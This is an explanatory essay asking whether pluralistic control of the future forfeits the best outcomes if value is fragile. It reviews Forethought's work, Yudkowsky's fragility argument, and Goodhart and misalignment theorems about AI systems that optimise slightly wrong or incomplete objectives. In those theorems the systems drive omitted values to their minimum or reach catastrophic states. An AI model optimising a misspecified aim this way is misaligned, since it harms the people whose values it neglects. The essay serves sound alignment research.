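# Does pluralistic control give up the best futures if value is fragile?

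## The argument and the terms it uses

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal morally, perhaps more than anything else about those choices. Much longtermist writing is about how humanity can avoid extinction. Another question is how good the future would be if humanity survives, which may depend partly on who controls it. Under pluralistic control, many holders of power with different values each decide part of how the future goes. Under unified control, a single person, close-knit group or AI system decides.

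A future that many parties share will probably be decent, because few people want anything terrible and those who care about something can protect it with their own share of the resources. It will probably also fall far short of the best, because most of the resources will go to something other than the best uses. A single controller might get nearly everything right, or might get it badly wrong with nobody left able to object. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a permanent world dictator, under whom society could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. There is little reason to run that risk if the best futures are only somewhat better than decent ones. But if they are thousands of times better, one could argue that sharing power gives up nearly everything worth having.

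The two kinds of control differ in whose values decide the outcome, whatever the institutions. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, including a democratic world republic. Such a republic counts as pluralistic control because its citizens want different things and each has a say. Bostrom also uses "singleton" for a world of separate cultures that have all come to hold the same basic values. That world has many rulers but hardly any pluralism in the sense used here.

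A controller has the right values if its values are correct. For the many people who doubt that any values are correct independently of what anyone thinks, William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) suggests reading "correct" as "what I would prefer after some ideal process of reflection". On that reading, two evaluators can disagree about whether a controller has the right values without either being mistaken. On both readings, having the right values includes acting on them, so a ruler who knew exactly what was best but did not care would not qualify.

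### A scale for the value of futures

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill assign numbers to the value of futures. Extinction, meaning that humans die out and nothing of moral worth takes their place, counts as 0. A best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. Such a future would be exceptionally lucky but need not be perfect. A near-best future scores at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5. Harmful futures score below 0, with no fixed minimum, and moral views differ enormously about how far below 0 the worst ones fall.

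The numbers in between get their meaning from gambles. Take some future F, and compare two prospects: F for certain, or a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Adjust p until neither prospect is better than the other. That p is the value of F. In symbols, with B for a best feasible future and E for extinction:

v(F) = p exactly when F is as good as (p chance of B, 1 − p chance of E).

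A future worth 0.2 is therefore as good as a one-in-five chance of a best feasible future with extinction the rest of the time. A future can score low on this scale even if most people alive today would call it wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, at peace, with nature restored and very little suffering among animals. In one of their illustrations, this society scores 0.8 on a view that puts a ceiling on value, and 0.0001 on a view where value has no ceiling and depends on the scale of the whole reachable universe. If only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, then many futures that seem splendid, even if guaranteed, are worse than a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this is not intuitively obvious.

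The 50% line on the scale has no special importance, since a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. The method works only for moral views that can rank every pair of prospects, do so consistently, and meet two technical conditions on how they treat mixtures of prospects (continuity and independence). This excludes views on which some futures are incomparable. A view can meet these requirements without being consequentialist, because someone can rank outcomes this way and still deny that people ought always to bring about the best one.

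### Expected value

The expected value of a prospect is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared future is certain to be worth 0.2. Suppose a single controller has a 30% chance of producing a future worth 0.9, a 60% chance of producing one worth 0, and a 10% chance of producing a harmful one worth −0.5. The controller's expected value is

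0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.27 − 0.05 = 0.22.

On these numbers, the controller's future has a slightly higher expected value than the shared one, although it turns out worse seven times in ten. The result also depends heavily on the chance of the good outcome. If the chance of harm stays at 10%, the two futures have equal expected value when the chance of the good outcome is about 28%.

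### The five steps

The case against pluralistic control runs as follows.

1. Most of the value that the future could have lies in a narrow range of futures.
2. The future reaches that range only if someone steers towards it deliberately and precisely.
3. Many steerers with different values will not steer precisely.
4. A controller with the right values would.
5. So pluralistic control gives up the upside.

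Step 1 is a claim about likely futures, which Moorhouse and MacAskill state fairly exactly. They consider the futures that could follow if humanity survives and people make no more serious effort than today to bring about the very best outcomes. A moral view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely among these, with a probability of, say, under 1%, and easygoing if many of them are mostly great. One reason to hold a fussy view is that value may be fragile, meaning that getting values slightly wrong loses most of the value a future could have had. The next two sections test step 1, first by examining how a small flaw could do so much damage, then by examining the theories of value that would make mostly-great futures rare.

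Because that test sets deliberate effort aside, a narrow target does not by itself make the best futures improbable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, draws a comparison with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight. Step 2 adds that the target can be reached only by aiming at it. That claim could be false, since flight also evolved in animals several times without anyone aiming at it. Some process that rewards other things, such as people pursuing their own interests, might conceivably carry the future into the narrow range as a by-product. The discussion of small flaws is also relevant here, because the more separate things have to go right, the less plausible it is that they all will by accident.

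Step 3 depends on the parties keeping their different values. If reflection led nearly everyone to the right values and moved them to act, it would hardly matter who held power. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected roughly this, even of a global dictator. The step also depends on the parties failing to bargain their way to a better result, for example through moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral standards.

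Step 3 is also ambiguous. "Not steering precisely" might mean that all parties share control of the whole future and it goes off course. Or it might mean that each party controls its own portion, in which case some portions could be excellent even if most are not. *Beyond Existential Risk* relies on this possibility of division, under which the future could have anything from about 0 to 100% of the achievable value, depending on how much of the cosmos goes to the groups that use it best. Two later sections discuss divided control, one without trade and one with it.

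Step 4 is a conditional claim about a controller who already has the right values, and it doesn't address how likely such a controller is. It still requires that one decision-maker be able to do what many cannot, and the section on the powers of a single decision-maker examines this requirement. The next section covers whether a real controller would have the right values at all, which is probably what most readers will want to challenge.

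Pluralistic control gives up what a rightly guided controller would achieve, but nobody can be sure that the controller they choose will have the right values. Step 5 is therefore not enough to justify preferring unified control. That also requires a probability that the controller's values are right, an estimate of the damage if they are wrong, and an attitude to risk. The sections on risk aversion and on uncertainty about fragility discuss this further step.

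### Where the steps come from

This argument combines claims from writers who had other purposes, and no single author has to hold all of it. The fragility claim behind steps 1 and 2 comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in reliable detail from human morality, and closed with the line "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." He was worried about minds that lack human values or some vital part of them, such as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Later formal work on the same problem, such as *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), also studies an agent whose objective differs from what humans value.

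None of this compares one human ruler with many. Yudkowsky's own sketch of a good future is rather plural, with a galactic civilisation of strange beings who trade, form alliances and pursue aims that present-day humans could not understand. An argument from fragility against pluralistic control requires the stronger claim that ordinary differences between human moral views are enough to lose most of the value, and the example of a paperclip machine is poor evidence for that.

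Step 4 draws on Bostrom's idea that a single agency at the top, a singleton, could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers may fail to solve. Bostrom also warned that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", because if it goes bad the whole civilisation goes with it, whereas states can go bad one at a time.

Moorhouse and MacAskill come closest to the full argument. They defend the narrow target at length and think that ordinary moral disagreement could lose most of the achievable value. But they do not draw conclusion 5, and in *Convergence and Compromise* they call it a "naive inference" to go from a narrow target to a future with an expected value barely above zero. MacAskill had earlier put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be, but raised his estimate to 5–10% after working through the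 arguments about convergence and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentration of power among the obstacles to a great future because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. They also see no reason why people with the right views would be more likely than others to win a contest of force.

They do consider a view similar to conclusion 5, that if nobody else will come to share your values, perhaps you should seek as much power as you can. They accept that there would be an argument for this if people's values never converged. But they reject it as the main practical lesson, because worlds in which many people do converge hold much more value, and in those worlds there are better things to do than accumulate power. MacAskill's list of practical priorities begins with preventing autocracy.

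### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the disagreement about this argument comes from conflating the chance of a near-best future, the expected value of the future, and what a risk-averse evaluator should prefer. A risk-averse evaluator prefers a safer prospect to a riskier one even if its expected value is somewhat lower.

The option with the better chance of a near-best future can have the lower expected value. In the invented example above, the controller had a 30% chance of a near-best future and the shared future had none. Unified control also had the higher expected value, but only by 0.22 to 0.20. If the controller's chance of success falls from 30% to 20%, and the worthless outcome becomes 10 percentage points more likely, the expected value of unified control drops to 0.13, below that of the shared future. The controller still has by far the better chance of a near-best future.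 Conclusion 5 would be true in both cases because it concerns only that chance.

A less artificial example comes from a toy model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*. Some people with power want to use distant galaxies in the best way, some have incompatible plans for them, and the rest are content with resources closer to home. The value of the future is the share of the distant galaxies that goes to people with the best plans. Suppose that the two ambitious types are equally common. If exactly one ambitious person holds power, the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If thousands do, each type gets close to half of the galaxies, and the future is almost certain to be worth about 0.5. The expected value is the same in both cases, but having thousands in power reduces the chances of a near-best future and of a worthless one from one half to almost zero. An evaluator who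 cares only about expected value should be indifferent between the two cases, and a risk-averse one should prefer to have thousands in power.

The risk premium is how much expected value an evaluator will give up for the safer prospect. In the first version of the invented example, anyone who prefers the shared future accepts a risk premium of at least 0.02. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale creates a difficulty for this idea because its values come from comparing gambles, so a gamble with higher expected value on the scale is the better prospect by construction. On this approach, someone who judges the sure 0.20 to be better than the controller's 0.22 has given the shared future too low a number.

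Caution then has to enter the argument in another way. It may apply to the choice itself, since, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, a person can think a gamble is the better prospect and still think it wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. Alternatively, one can measure the value of futures without using gambles, for instance by adding up the wellbeing in them, and then ask how much of that total is worth giving up for safety.

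## Why a small flaw might cost most of the value

People often accept step 1, the claim that the target is narrow, because they think value is fragile. But they use "fragile" for two different mechanisms. A future might lack something that everything else depends on, so that getting the rest right achieves little. Or someone might pursue a nearly right aim so hard that the resulting future satisfies the aim but lacks much of what is truly valuable. An argument for one mechanism doesn't necessarily support the other.

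### A missing ingredient

*Value is Fragile* makes its case with imaginary minds that have almost all human values but lack one. One lacks boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another cares about having the right feelings but not about whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third values everything humans value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this third mind is possible.

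Yudkowsky argues that most goals give a mind reason to explore only until it has found a good option, and then to repeat that option indefinitely. He therefore rejects the objection that any advanced mind would come to dislike repetition because boredom is useful. Bored humans want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a peculiarity of how humans evolved. A mind without that desire would have no reason to acquire it later, so the loss would be permanent.

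Yudkowsky held that more than one omission of this kind would be enough by itself to leave the future worthless, but he explicitly denied that every omission would. This claim is weaker than people sometimes take it to be.

None of these minds much resembles a human ruler or electorate. Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples closer to ordinary moral disagreement in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought. Suppose a future society fills the world with beings in constant bliss who have no autonomy and never grow or learn. If a good life requires friendship, knowledge and achievement, this future has lost almost everything. If only conscious experience matters, a society of rich, striving lives is wasteful, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss. People who disagree about wellbeing can mostly ignore the dispute today, since money, health and education help on nearly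 any account of it, but a society able to design new kinds of beings could not ignore it.

The treatment of digital minds raises a similar problem. If they matter morally and people own them as software, most of the population might live far worse than it could. But if they receive full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon control society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. How much a ruler values the future could matter just as much. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year gives a year five centuries from now less than one twenty-thousandth of the weight of the present one, and would sacrifice almost all later value for modest gains now.

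Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a present-day example. Farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, and this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Even if that estimate is wrong, the example shows how a society can become rich and free while most of its members overlook a flaw that is enormous on some moral views. The examples don't settle which moral view is correct, but they make it hard to find an option that is safe on every view.

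### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a simple model of how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. In it, the value of a future is the product of N factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A future can then do well on average and still be nearly worthless. In their example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021.

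With five factors, the mean value is easy to work out. Each factor averages 1/2, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages:

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

Half of all futures in this model score below 0.01, and three quarters score below about 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill present the model with the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future, although their usual standard is the 99.99th percentile, about 0.64.

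Dividing these numbers by 0.64 puts them on the scale where a best feasible future is worth 1. The average future is worth about 0.05, and about 0.6% of futures are mostly great, just under the 1% threshold for a fussy view. If the standard is the 99.9th percentile instead, the share is about 1.6%, just over the threshold. So even five independent factors make a borderline case for a narrow target, and each added factor strengthens it.

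In the model, a small flaw removes only a small part of a future's value. If four factors are perfect and one is 0.9, the future loses a tenth of its value. If all five are 0.9, its value is still 0.59. The typical future does badly because the model gives every factor an even chance of being below one half. If each factor were instead drawn uniformly from between 0.8 and 1, the mean value would be 0.59. The model therefore supports the claim that one large flaw is enough to ruin a future, provided that large flaws are common.

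Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two analogies for the idea that value really is a product of many factors. First, individual wealth has roughly the distribution one would expect if many contributing factors multiplied. Second, a person whose life goes well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the best-off. The second analogy is more relevant, since wealth is not valuable in itself. But many people with chronic pain have lives well worth living, which suggests that the factors in a life only partly multiply.

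One objection is that the factors are probably correlated, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about wellbeing and population. Another is that they may be partly substitutable, so that more happiness makes up for less diversity. The table gives the model's results when correlation and substitutability are each taken to the extreme. In each case, the best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile.

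| How five factors combine | Mean value | Best feasible future | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, always equal to one another | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

The share of mostly-great futures rises about twentyfold if the factors are fully correlated, and most futures become mostly great if the factors can fully substitute for one another. The truth presumably lies between these cases and the original model. The factors could also be negatively correlated. If they compete for the same resources, a future that does very well on one will tend to do worse on another, and excellent futures will be rarer than if the factors were independent.

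The model also leaves out harm, because no factor can fall below 0. If one factor is the average quality of lives, which can be negative, and another is the number of lives, then a larger population makes a miserable future worse. If quality were equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the mean value of the future would be 0 and half of all futures would be harmful. Simply letting several factors go negative would not work, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a future that was bad in two ways would count as good.

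### A nearly right aim, pursued hard

In the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, draws a broader lesson from Yudkowsky's work: extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to worthless or horrible outcomes. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and optimising for it means finding and bringing about high-scoring outcomes. Value fragility in this sense can hold between any two agents. If their values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimises intensely will be poor by the other's standards.

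A small flaw in an aim can lose most of the value even when the aim leaves out no ingredient of value. The reasoning comes from economist Charles Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and specifically from a variant called "extremal Goodhart". Among familiar options, those that score well on a slightly wrong aim also tend to have high true value, so following the aim works well. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of mostly unfamiliar options, where that correlation disappears. We should then expect the top-scoring option to be worth about as much as one picked at random, which is almost nothing, because a random arrangement of matter has almost no value.

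Carlsmith grants that this argument is not conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on that explanation.

Suppose that there are a million options, and that the aim's scores and the true values are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and are linearly related apart from random scatter. Let their correlation be 0.9. The highest score among a million draws from a bell curve is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The true value of the option with that score is on average

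0.9 × 4.86 ≈ 4.4 standard deviations above the mean.

The best attainable true value is also about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so someone who follows the slightly wrong aim gets about 90% of the possible gain. Searching a billion options would not change that percentage. Extreme optimisation alone therefore does not make a slightly wrong aim disastrous.

But an option with 90% of the gain in standard deviations can have much less than 90% of the value. If value is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve. Suppose this curve has a standard deviation of 2, and the aim has a correlation of 0.9 with the logarithm. The chosen option falls about 0.49 standard deviations short of the best, so its value is typically about e^(−0.97), or 38%, of the best, which means that a mild error in the aim loses most of the value. The figure of 2 is invented,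 but it is close to the spread in the five-factor model, where the logarithm does not follow an exact bell curve because each factor is capped at 1.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The calculation changes more if the aim is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. The errors then have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In that case, the option with the highest score is probably the one whose score most exceeds its true value.

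El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They prove several theorems about what happens to G as one selects a smaller and smaller top fraction by M. Except in one worst-case theorem, they assume the error is independent of the goal.

When both the goal and the error follow bell curves, the correlation between M and G within the top fraction of options falls towards zero as that fraction shrinks, but extremely slowly. This is compatible with the 90% result above, because the average value of G among the selected options keeps rising even as M becomes a poor guide to the differences between them. When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the average value of G reaches a plateau, after which further optimisation neither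 raises nor lowers it.

A power-law error, which has a heavier tail, gives a much worse result if the goal is still bounded between 0 and 1. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the goal first rises, then falls sharply, and eventually returns to its value without selection. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, this happens even though the overall correlation between measure and goal is above 0.99999. Their rule of thumb is that, with a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can backfire. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The theorem behind the rule applies to very small errors, so the 49% figure is a rough extrapolation.

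A heavy tail in the goal has the opposite effect. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between the measure and the goal within the top fraction approaches 1, and optimising the measure is an excellent way to pursue the goal. This case could be relevant because some futures may be vastly better than others, as the next section discusses. The result depends on which tail is heavier, and nobody has measured either one for moral value.

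The assumption of independence also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the errors have the heaviest tails where the goal is worst, optimising the measure can make the goal worse without limit, even when the errors average zero at every level of the goal. They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best algorithm had a true score of 56,539, but the one with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, less than 2% as much.

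In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined dependence between goal and error more closely. They found that for bell curves where the goal varies more than the error, the true goal still rises in proportion to the measure, whether or not goal and error are independent. In standard deviations, the proportion equals the correlation, so the 90% result still holds. They then constructed a case with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, in which large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. In this case, optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, this happens faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. We can't tell from one constructed case how common such relationships are, but it is enough to show that a strong correlation is not always safe.

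### Omissions and bad trade-offs

Other theorems describe the aim by what it leaves out or misweighs, which brings them closer to Yudkowsky's examples. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A machine's aim includes only some of these attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because anything above that level uses resources that could raise an included one.

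Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising the incomplete aim makes the person arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the aim mentions. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns and certain technical conditions hold. Another is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, even the best-behaved optimiser of the incomplete aim eventually does harm.

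The result depends heavily on the requirement about how low an attribute can fall. One of their examples is a website that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can go below 0. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. An optimiser that maximises only revenue and engagement sets each of them to about 7.1 and the others to 0, for a total of about 14. The person loses about 30% of the value, which is serious but not most of it. If utility were the product of the four attributes, the same optimiser would reduce it from 625 to 0. An omission thus destroys most of the value if the missing attribute can become very bad, or if the others are worth little without it.

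An aim can include everything people care about and still get the trade-offs wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies aims that rise with every such attribute but trade one for another at the wrong rate. Pursuing such an aim leads to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, but people may still hate that state. In the paper's example, a restaurant's software aims to increase both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and ends up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction.

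The theorem assumes that the attributes cannot grow without limit and that true value rises continuously with each. Under these assumptions, there is an aim of this kind that holds true value at or below a given level if and only if some state of the kind just described has a true value that low. Winter Cross and coauthors stress that they prove only that bad aims exist, and do not estimate how likely anyone is to adopt one.

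*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, describes another kind of small error. In its constructed example, an agent can reach a valuable final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn any more reward. The agent's aim is accurate except that it also rewards being at an intermediate step, by one twentieth as much as reaching the final goal. As a result, the agent stays at the intermediate step permanently. The error is small compared with the final reward but large compared with the average reward the agent could otherwise earn. A person who valued holding power slightly for its own sake might similarly keep preparing for a good future without ever bringing it about.

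### What counts as slightly wrong

Carlsmith reports that Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objected that Yudkowsky's cases are all rather specific sorts of "slightly different". A mind that never gets bored differs from humans by one item on a list, but it is not obviously close to them in any other sense. Someone who tires of repetition a little less than average is also slightly different, and there is no reason to expect that person's ideal future to be worthless.

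The objection can be made precise, because one kind of small error is provably harmless. Let V be true value and A the aim's estimate of it, and suppose that A is never off by more than ε for any possible future. Let a be the future that A ranks highest and b the truly best one. Then

V(a) ≥ A(a) − ε ≥ A(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

If the value someone optimises for differs from true value by at most ε in every future, the future they choose will be at most 2ε worse than the best one, however hard they optimise. If the largest error is 0.05, for example, they lose at most 0.1. An argument that value is fragile must therefore involve errors that are large in at least some futures.

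A rare error can still be large. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that, for any continuous set of values, there is an aim that agrees with them as closely as one likes almost everywhere but leads to the worst outcome. The proof adds a thin spike to the aim at the worst point, so that the worst outcome is rated best. In a finite version, two trains approach a junction, and the controlling software ranks three of the four switch settings correctly but rates the one that causes a crash as the best. The authors note that the spike is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural aims that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

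How natural the errors are depends on where the aim comes from. Someone who writes down a list of values may forget an item, as Yudkowsky feared. A system that learns from many examples tends to make different mistakes. For example, nobody can write a complete description of a human face, and someone who tried might forget to mention nostrils, but image generators that learned from photographs produce convincing faces that include them. If values can be learned in the same way, the approximation may be good enough, and it wouldn't matter that values are hard to write down.

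This reply is limited, though, because an image generator only produces faces similar to those it learned from. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest can produce something that no person would recognise as a face. Similarly, a learned approximation of value may be good enough for producing familiar futures but not for finding the best one in a vast space. The approximation is reassuring only if its errors stay small in unfamiliar futures, or if nobody uses it to pursue futures far from familiar ones.

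Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to calculate how much information a safe aim would need. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a fixed aim over outcomes. They assume that optimising an arbitrary aim would produce something close to worthless, that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, and that how valuable an outcome is has nothing to do with whether it is attainable. If the aim is to yield an acceptable result on average, it must then contain at least

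(1/p) × D bits of information about true values.

Here p is the highest chance that the agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D increases the further an acceptable result is above what an arbitrary aim would produce. The factor 1/p arises because any one outcome known to be safe may be unattainable, so the aim has to cover a long list of alternatives.

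The bound can be modest or enormous. If an arbitrary aim leads to a value of about 0.01, an acceptable result is 0.5 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. They also make a very strong assumption of independence, which implies that learning that one future is good gives no information about a nearly identical one, whereas human judgements usually carry over. A second theorem in the paper allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but still none between groups. Its bound can remain large, depending on how likely each group is to be attainable. The result is a good reason not to assume that values are easy to learn, but it is only weak evidence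 that they must be hard to learn.

### The price of gentler optimisation

If the danger comes from optimising too hard, one answer is to optimise less. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends designs such as Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which picks at random from some top fraction of options instead of taking the one with the highest score. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even if an aim can contain only a little information about true values, there is some aim that, when optimised to a limited degree, improves on the starting point, provided that some of the policies that look equally good at the start are really better than others.

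Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first works if the machine can leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, because gains on the aim are then real gains. The second is for people to keep revising the aim to focus on whatever matters most at the moment, which works as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Both assume that somebody outside the machine still has the right values and the power to intervene.

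These are good ways of avoiding disaster, but they can make the best futures harder to reach. In the earlier case of a million options, with bell curves and a correlation of 0.9, picking at random from the top 1% by the aim gives an average true value of 0.9 × 2.67, or about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. That is only about half of the best attainable gain, compared with 90% for full optimisation. With heavy-tailed errors, picking at random from the top 1% could easily be better than full optimisation. If one doesn't know which case applies, holding back gives up some of the upside in return for protection against a bad aim. These methods are therefore of limited use to the argument against pluralistic control, which is about reaching the best futures and not merely avoiding terrible ones.

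### The fragility that survives

A defensible claim is that a flaw in an optimiser's values loses most of the value in two cases. One is when the flaw leaves out something essential that competes with the optimiser's goals, and the other is when the error becomes very large in the unfamiliar futures that hard optimisation favours. The broader claim that any slight difference in values loses most of the value is false. It fails for errors that are small everywhere, and for moderate random errors when values follow bell curves.

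Giving a good the wrong weight is usually less dangerous than leaving it out. Suppose value is the square root of the product of two goods, and someone has a fixed budget to divide between them. An even split is best. If they overrate one good and spend 70% of the budget on it, they still get 92% of the best value, and if they spend 90% on it, they get 60%. They end up with nothing only if they give the other good no weight. Wrong weights can do more harm if the goods are substitutes, because the entire budget may go to the inferior good. But a small misjudgement has this effect only when the two goods are close in value per unit of resources, and then the loss is small too.

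Human disagreements include both kinds of difference. Two people who both value freedom and equality but weigh them somewhat differently probably don't seriously threaten each other's ideal future. But people also disagree about whether some things matter at all. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with blissful lives inside a machine that simulates reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal futures might be nearly as empty as one full of paperclips. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a route through the city centre and then split towards distant suburbs. The systems agree about charity and theft but might, if carried to extremes, recommend completely different uses of the universe.

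Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would produce a far better future than a paperclip machine would. They could still lose most of the achievable value, since a future worth 0.1 out of a possible 1 is far better than one worth 0. How much they would lose depends on whether their differences would persist after reflection and on how demanding the correct theory of value is. It also depends on whether anyone would optimise as hard as the argument requires, which is less certain when many parties share power.

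The surviving form of fragility is also a problem for unified control. A controller whose values are nearly right but leave out one essential thing could lose most of the value, and the harder it optimised, the less of the missing thing would remain. Under pluralistic control, someone else might still value that thing and have resources to spend on it.

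## Which theories of value make the target narrow

Someone could accept every danger described so far and still think that most of the likely futures are about as good as a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one such position "easygoing liberalism". People who hold it care that others get to live the lives they want, and don't much mind what those lives are. They expect material abundance and personal freedom to be more or less enough.

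The test case for this position is common-sense utopia, the peaceful society of a hundred billion happy people described earlier, where people can choose among many cultures and science advances without endangering anyone. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a guarantee of this society with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but this implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. To count it as mostly great, an easygoing liberal must also prefer it to a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

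Moorhouse and MacAskill think that intuition is misleading, partly for a psychological reason. People often believe that one more thing would make their lives nearly ideal, then get it and notice how much is still missing. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might similarly see enormous room for improvement. This is fairly weak evidence, since people also get used to good circumstances even when those circumstances are as good as ever.

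In their main argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available. A view is bounded if it limits how good a world could be in principle, and unbounded if it doesn't. They argue that nearly all plausible views of either kind are fussy, so mostly-great futures are rare unless people aim for them.

### Linear views

On a linear view, twice the resources produce twice the value if people use them equally well. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which measures the value of a world by the sum of the wellbeing in it. Linear views are also separable at large scales, which means that each region of space and time adds its own value whatever happens elsewhere. If a best feasible future uses everything in the best way, the value of any other future is roughly

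share of reachable resources used × average efficiency of their use,

where the best use has an efficiency of 1.

A future is mostly great only if society uses a large share of the reachable resources and uses them efficiently. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would score about 0.00000000005, because about 20 billion galaxies are reachable. A society that used 80% of all reachable resources at 60% efficiency would score 0.48 and just miss being mostly great.

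The need for scale may not narrow the target much, however. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think humanity will probably settle many other star systems if it survives. If so, a good share of likely futures would be large enough, and the argument depends mainly on how efficiently people use the resources they reach.

### Are the best uses far better than the rest?

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all others. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries all follow this pattern. Experiences may follow it too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought were worth ten years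 of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating, but in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that if value is separable, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer producing a brief moment of bliss. There are astronomically many possible arrangements, so it would be surprising if many of them came close to the best.

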